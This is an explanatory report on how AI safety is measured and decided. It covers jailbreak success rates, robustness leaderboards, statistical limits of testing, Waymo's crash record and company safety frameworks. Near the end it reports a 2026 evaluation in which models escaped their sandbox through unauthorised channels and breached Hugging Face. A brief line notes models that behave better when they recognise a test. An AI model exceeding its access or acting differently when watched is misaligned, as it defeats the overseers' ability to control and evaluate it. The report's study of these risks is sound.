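Most testers of language models' safeguards send harmful requests and count the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, or sometimes the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The second rate can be much higher than the first. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 40% over ten attempts and 92% over fifty.

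Small differences in how testers word a request also change the result. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 harmful requests from an existing safety test and gave each to 11 openly available models in 20 versions that differed only in minor details of wording and format. Another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety scores under the best and worst versions differed by at least 5 percentage points, and for one model by 20.

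This is the source of the 5% to 20% that Levy and Perl cite for leading models, but their summary is slightly imprecise. The models were fairly small, and the figures are differences between average scores. Responses to individual requests may have changed more often than that, because the average stays the same when a new wording gains one refusal and loses another.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Mood Matters*. They reworded 100 harmful requests in seven ways without changing the meaning, and gave 16 open models ten chances to answer each version. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was 15 to 71 percentage points higher with the most effective rewording than with the original wording.

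An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. When Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of its decisions, people disagreed with ten. In nine of those, the judge had counted an answer as a refusal when the person thought the model had complied, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher. In one experiment, training on more varied wording cut the highest success rate from 85% to 8%, which suggests the weakness can be at least partly fixed.

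Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI for security, published the newest comparison of commercial models in a public tracker launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and in 94.3% against an open Nvidia model. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, a single attempt would have succeeded against the Nvidia model only about 17% of the time, so a test that allowed one attempt would have made it look much safer.

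Gray Swan (2026) also does private testing for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. It says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's own model did poorly, which gives some support to that claim.

### How long experts need

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures how much work it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers call a way past them a jailbreak, or a universal jailbreak if it works on a wide range of harmful requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that in May 2024 the institute tested four leading models and got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when it repeated the same attacks five times.

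Safeguards on some models have since become much stronger. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that made the earlier system answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took them more than 7 hours and required a new method. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

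The comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. UK AISI found the same systems much easier to break on other subjects, and basic, widely known methods worked on some recent models. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards.

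More capable models are not reliably better protected against attacks. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

Developers have not made any system unbreakable. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Automation also makes it harder to use expert hours as a measure of robustness, because a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find may take much less human time with a program.

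### One model, two verdicts

In July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cybersecurity safeguards "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI said it had dealt with them. Later that month FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested the released model and found none.

FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built a program to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each of four models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking.

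| Model | Random attacks that worked, of 1,000 | Expert-guided attacks that worked, of 500 | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible. UK AISI's specialists attacked an earlier version and could invent new methods, while FAR.AI combined known methods and tested the model after OpenAI's repairs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own account, stresses that surviving the test is "not a certificate of safety" and that FAR.AI held back some attacks. The dollar figures are also calculated for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's program.

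The results therefore depend heavily on who attacks. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of random attacks worked, compared with 77% of expert-guided attacks. But expert guidance made no difference against the two strongest models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single score.

The result of a robustness test also depends on how long the testers have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the weaknesses were of no use to an attacker, but after further analysis they found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time.

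The most contentious choice in measuring robustness is what counts as a failure. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a way to make it search for software vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help than other public models would. A jailbreak that worked on a small share of hacking requests would not count as a failure in FAR.AI's test, but a government worried about those requests could reasonably treat it as one. Anthropic later asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

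An answer counted as harmful may also be of little use to an attacker. UK AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attack success rate of 20% could therefore be trivial or alarming, depending on whether the answers were vague or gave correct instructions for making a weapon.

### What a claim of robustness must state

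A claim that a model is robust should name the version tested and the safeguards switched on. It should also describe the attackers' skill, tools and access, how many attempts or hours they had, and what counted as success. For tests with random changes, it should state the size and kind of change and the confidence at which a mistake counts. These details do not show whether enough tests were run to support the resulting figure.

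The claim should also include how many harmless requests the model refused. China's standard for chatbots limits these refusals too. Scale AI's *Fortress* test contains more than 1,000 harmful requests written by experts, each paired with a similar harmless one. It scores each model separately on harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

To state GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness properly, OpenAI might report that, in July 2026, none of 1,500 attacks built from publicly known techniques made the released model answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in any subject tested. OpenAI would also need to report how many harmless requests the model refused, and to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its safeguards.

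## How many successful tests show that an AI system is safe enough?

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have missed a weakness that let through one attack in 10,000. A run of successful tests puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often a system fails, but lowering that limit to the level required in aviation takes far more testing than anyone can do.

### The rule of three

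Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small (e is about 2.718). A tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures can ask how large *p* would have to be to make such a clean run unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5%, then

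e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so *np* = 3.0 and *p* = 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were that high or higher, a run with no failures would happen at most one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim. If the developer then repairs the fault, a strict tester would treat the repaired system as new and start counting again from zero.

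If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the drug would cause liver failure in almost 10,000 people if 10 million later took it.

Testing is harder for a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day. If its developer asks a million test questions and finds no dangerous answers, the rate could still be almost 3 in a million, or 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take 3 billion test answers with no dangerous ones among them. A computer could generate that many, but a person or program would have to judge each one. Automated judges like the one that Klerings and colleagues checked make far too many mistakes to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. Users would ask the chatbot as many questions in three days as the test requires.

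Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand.

### What testing could not show in 1993

Computer scientists worked through this problem long before modern AI, when aircraft makers were starting to use software for flight controls. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), then looked for ways to avoid such long tests. One was to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults, and to extrapolate. That does not help much, because the last faults are the rarest, and finding them takes about as long as the test it was meant to replace.

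Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two would hardly ever fail in the same hour. But in an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and in a million tests the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at very low failure rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

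Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They concluded that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, someone with no other evidence should give it a roughly even chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident in a failure rate of one per billion hours after a modest test must therefore have been nearly that confident before the test began.

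The two papers showed that confidence in such software had to come from something other than testing, not that the software was dangerous. Airliners with electronic flight controls have since had an excellent safety record, so a system can be far safer than anyone could demonstrate beforehand.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing. A proof covers every input within its scope, including ones no tester would think to try. But for neural networks, exact proof methods work only at small sizes. Levy and Perl put the limit at a few thousand artificial neurons and note that the methods need full access to the network's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders. One exact method ran past its 24-hour limit on networks only slightly larger than the 300-neuron ones used to check RoMA. Chatbots add another difficulty, because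 a proof needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour, and nobody has one for "a dangerous answer".

It is easier to restrict what surrounds the model. *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, an opinion article by Somani (2026), recommends making whole classes of failure impossible by design, as the programming language Rust does with many memory errors. For example, a company can prevent an AI agent from emptying its bank account by denying the agent access to the account. This protects the money however the model behaves, and the company only has to test the access controls, which are ordinary software.

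Designers can also require less reliability from each part. Suppose an AI system controls a machine and a separate, simpler device shuts the machine down in an emergency. If the shutdown device must fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies, 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would be enough, which is a feasible number. The benefit depends on the AI system and the shutdown device not failing for the same reason, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined.

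### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars have the fullest public accident record of any AI technology, and their most serious failure, a death, is rare but not as rare as a flight-control failure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much driving it would take to show that a self-driving fleet did no worse than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

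Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and safer cars would take even longer. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one could show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

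Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before selling them. They were right, but the fleets grew well beyond a hundred cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Nearly all of those miles came from carrying the public, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to let the cars carry passengers.

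### How Waymo compares itself with people

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Estimating the human crash rate takes more work.

1. Waymo's researchers start with police records of injury crashes in the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. They leave out freeways.
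2. They count the vehicles in those crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.
3. They raise the total because, by NHTSA's estimate, drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

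The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo, or roughly 1,020 crashes against 180 over the whole distance. The third step is the easiest to dispute, because the 32% is a national estimate and may not hold in each city. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower, so the correction increases Waymo's advantage but is not the only reason for it.

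An outside study found broadly similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer reportable crashes overall. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The researchers left out crashes they judged an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, and another team might have judged differently.

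The comparison with human drivers has other weak points. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley. Raifman thinks they are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today", which means mild weather and mapped cities. Waymo concedes that its cities have little snow and that it cannot adjust its comparison for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Sceptics also told the newspaper that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. Deliberate concealment would be risky, because NHTSA can investigate and a crash that injures someone usually involves another party with a reason to complain.

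Waymo's cars are also newer than most. In a 25-million-mile study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims, so new brakes and sensors explain little of the difference.

Trends, like averages, need careful interpretation. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of that drop is improvement, but some reflects a change in what counts as a crash. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report trivial bumps, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway.

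Waymo doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave them out for human drivers too. For example, in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found only two crashes of this kind among 78 serious ones between August 2025 and March 2026, too few to change the 82% much.

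The same review found that other vehicles had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 crashes, and that Waymo's own mistakes were almost always stops in the wrong place. Consistent with this, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers have, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. A cautious car that stops without warning may not be legally at fault and still get hit more often than necessary.

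### How many people have died?

Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal crashes by late August 2026, and none appears to have been Waymo's fault. In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco crashed at high speed into vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car. In the third crash, in Dallas, a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

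Waymo's figures end before the Dallas crash, so they include two deaths in 271 million miles. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three would be expected. With two deaths, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 6.3 divided by the distance, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate. The record is therefore consistent with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths.

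The limit counts the two deaths, although the Waymos did not cause them, because the human rate also includes deaths that the surviving driver did nothing to cause. Without the two deaths, the limit would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure, but a fair comparison would also have to remove such deaths from the human rate.

The record on serious injuries is much more informative. In Los Angeles, Waymo reported no crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone in 67 million miles, and estimated that human drivers would have had 11. By the rule of three, a record of zero crashes is compatible with an expected number of up to three, so Waymo's true rate there is very probably at least 70% lower than that of human drivers. A clean record would be weak evidence of improvement if human drivers would have had only two or three such crashes.

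### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, saying they posed an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

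Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo then paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software repair, and that the November incidents came after that repair. In its recall filing, Waymo had described more than a dozen drives into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo responded to the DMV by pointing out that the latest work-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other cities while it reviewed its performance.

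The 82% figure was no defence, because it leaves out freeways. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, and the setting is different. A Waymo engineering director quoted in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* says that higher speeds make collisions there more severe.

The problem could have gone unnoticed even if the overall crash rate had included freeways. Suppose that Waymo drove 95% of its miles on ordinary streets, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and 5% on freeways, with 5 per million. Its overall rate would be 0.89, still 76% below the human rate on ordinary streets, even though its cars had more than seven times as many injury crashes per mile on freeways as on ordinary streets.

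The absence of injuries, like success in a short test, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 15 drives into work zones had all ended without a collision, the chance of a collision on each could still be as high as 18%. Construction workers behind a barrier also get no benefit from the ride, and they rely on drivers to obey the barrier. By November, Waymo had already tried and failed to repair a fault, so the DMV had reason to expect it to happen again.

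The freeway ban could lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, because passengers may instead ride with human drivers, who also hit construction workers. But nobody has the mileage to show that Waymo's cars are safer. The DMV also kept the restriction narrow. Waymo could keep carrying passengers on other streets and testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and it can resume freeway rides once it shows that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

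### Which driver should the car match?

The DMV and Waymo were applying different standards of safety, and the law in Britain adds another.

| Standard | Where it comes from | Does a harmless drive into a closed work zone count against the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes than the average driver | Waymo's published comparison | No, because nobody was hurt |
| At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, because a careful driver would have seen the signs |
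| No unreasonable risk of accidents | US federal vehicle safety law | Yes, if the cause is a defect that could hurt someone |

The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, and beating the average reduces crashes. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing a car only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so few passengers would be satisfied with a taxi driver who was merely better than average. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, and distraction in 10%.

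The British Act requires ministers to write safety principles that will make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which courts apply to single manoeuvres, so it suits a case like the work zones. It is harder to turn into a crash rate. Waymo uses a similar model driver, sober and watching the road, in some of its research, but says it cannot calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, the test distance would rise from 275 million miles to 550 million.

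In the United States, cars do not need federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. That is why Waymo could recall about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses while its overall injury record was excellent. The unreasonable-risk standard works well for a known fault in one setting, but it does not define how much risk is unreasonable before a fault appears. As Koopman objects, a car can meet the standard merely by not being dangerous enough to recall.

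Some people want a stricter standard than any of these. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, thinks self-driving cars "need to be held to a higher standard". One reason is that a fault in Waymo's software is in every car at once, unlike a single driver's mistake, and this is how three of the cars entered the same closure. But a higher standard could do harm if it keeps a safer car off the road while people go on dying in crashes with human drivers.

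### From the test to ordinary use

The rule of three works only if the trials are a fair sample of the inputs the system will later receive. Tests in English provide little evidence about a chatbot's answers in Bengali. If 5% of a chatbot's billion daily questions came in untested languages, the limit of 3 in a million would not apply to those 50 million questions. The trials also have to be independent. A thousand questions, each reworded a thousand ways, provide less evidence than a million different questions.

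A trial counts as a success only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Somani recounts how Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts, processed hundreds of thousands of cases and seemed to work. It wrongly averaged people's income over time and so demanded money they did not owe. More cases of the same kind would have produced more wrong demands and no warning, because the faulty rule also defined what counted as a correct answer.

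Some AI models also appear to recognise tests, and may behave better in them than they do in ordinary use.

Developers can narrow the gap by releasing a system to a small group first and checking a random sample of what it does there. Waymo did a version of this when it opened its freeway service in three areas in November 2025 and added more cities later. This method gives better evidence than laboratory tests, but it exposes people, including construction workers who never agreed to take part, to the failures it is meant to find.

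## How do AI companies decide that a model is safe enough?

AI companies decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough, following their own policies, which they usually call safety frameworks. Twelve developers published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and laws in California and Europe now require the largest developers to have one. Companies describe in some detail what a model must be able to do before they treat it as dangerous, but they are much vaguer about how much danger they accept once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's hardest decisions in 2026 depended on how much of this remaining danger to accept.

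### From a list of disasters to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps.

1. **List the severe harms.** OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to one: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.
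2. **Set capability thresholds.** A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could create a danger without precedent, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with nobody guiding it.
3. **Run evaluations.** OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and can ask experts to investigate further. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals.
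4. **Apply safeguards.** A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
5. **Decide.** A panel reads a report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release it.

Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to detect when a model is getting close to one. Other developers' policies are similar, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features they share.

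OpenAI tracks a danger only if tests can measure it and it meets certain other conditions. It puts dangers that do not yet qualify on a research list, which in 2025 included models that carry out long attacks without human direction and models that undermine their own safeguards. Not setting a threshold that nobody can test is reasonable, but it leaves some of the least understood dangers without one.

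### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, advises on whether a model is safe enough. The chief executive, or a delegate, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the panel. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions, and the board can reverse them.

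Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether a model was safe enough. Before a release, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils, which review a safety case for any model that has reached a critical level.

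In each company, the people who judge the evidence work for the organisation that wants to sell the model. A board can correct a chief executive, but it is also responsible for the company's success. One advantage of this arrangement is that the staff know the model better than anyone outside. Another is that a chief executive who doesn't have to wait for a panel can stop a dangerous project within hours, as easily as approve one.

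### A limit on risk or a limit on ability

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a company promises that no release will raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Its analysts think that 2,000 criminal groups could use its model, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of carrying out such an attack without it. The total chance is then about 2% a year. If the model made every group 20% more likely to succeed, the total would rise by 0.4 points to 2.4%, which is four times the allowed increase. If it made them 4% more likely to succeed, the total would rise by only 0.08 points and the company could release the model. No existing test can reliably tell a 4% increase from a 20% one.

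A capability threshold sets what a model can do before extra safeguards apply. For example, a company might promise those safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 5 of 20 well-defended test networks without help. Companies prefer this kind of limit mainly because testers can count the successes and have an answer in days. They probably also prefer it because they don't have to publish an acceptable number of deaths.

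The figure of 5 networks out of 20 does not measure how much harm the model would do. A company can connect a limit on ability to a limit on risk by stating a risk it will not exceed, estimating roughly what ability would take a model past it, and using that ability as the trigger. The NRC's staff did something similar when they turned a goal for limiting deaths among people living near nuclear plants into a limit on core damage. Governments have a better claim than companies to set the risk limit, since the public bears the risk.

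A capability threshold determines when a model needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI judges safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. The framework does not define those levels, whereas HSE gives a figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for industrial accidents of almost the same size.

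### More dangerous than what?

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. This makes sense up to a point, because a chatbot that refuses to explain a technique protects hardly anyone if any library has a book explaining it. Anthropic used this argument to defend Claude Fable 5 after the jailbreak in June 2026.

Whether a model is judged safe enough depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to what people could get from the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Because that date is fixed, a new model isn't judged harmless just because it is similar to last year's.

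A moving baseline lets the accepted risk rise with each release. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year, and every company may release a model that raises the current risk by up to a tenth. If each release adds the maximum, the risk is 1.1% after the first, 1.21% after the second and about 2.6% after the tenth, though no company has broken its rule. If every company had to measure the total risk against the original 1%, it could never pass 1.1%.

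OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It promises to do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the rival. The last promise offers little protection if the rival is careless. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective. Only its own judgment that this would meaningfully increase the overall risk would prevent it.

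Other companies have also made their promises depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might follow its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. A year later Anthropic rewrote its policy, which had promised a pause if safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

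The best argument for this is that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave the market to careless ones. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, the risk rises even though each would have preferred to hold back.

### Marks out of a hundred

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published scores for all twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations and reasons for each mark. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

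| What SaferAI assessed | Median company | Best mark any company earned on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition that anyone could check. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

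The benchmark behind these marks comes from a proposal whose lead author also worked on the scoring, so companies lost some marks for not following SaferAI's own recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what a company does. A careful company that writes little down would therefore score badly.

The companies' main reply is that the science cannot yet support precise figures. OpenAI came close to saying this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and explained that new abilities emerge at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues also see no scientific consensus, but add that emerging company practices may undermine established risk management.

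A company that cannot calculate its risk accurately can still state how much risk it would accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals in 1986 even though it thought risk estimates were too uncertain to use for licensing. The difficulty of measuring risk is an even weaker justification for poor governance, which can be improved without new science. SaferAI rated twelve companies on whether they had a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit.

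### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, reported a break-in in mid-July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They compromised some of OpenAI's systems and then got into parts of Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model, used only internally, that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

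Outsiders learned the details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement and promised more in the coming weeks. OpenAI (2026) said in its updated statement that its board's safety committee was overseeing the company's review.

OpenAI's published thresholds did little to prevent the break-in because they mostly governed release. Once a model reached the High level in hacking, the framework required protection against the model's own misbehaviour, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", which does not clearly include a test. Testing a model that rarely refuses is a good way to discover its full abilities, but it is also more dangerous. OpenAI had recognised part of the problem in 2025, when it wrote that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise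 the company's ability to manage every other risk.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products against the same kind of behaviour and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company was protecting outsiders better when customers used its models than when it ran its own experiments.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. For Critical models, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

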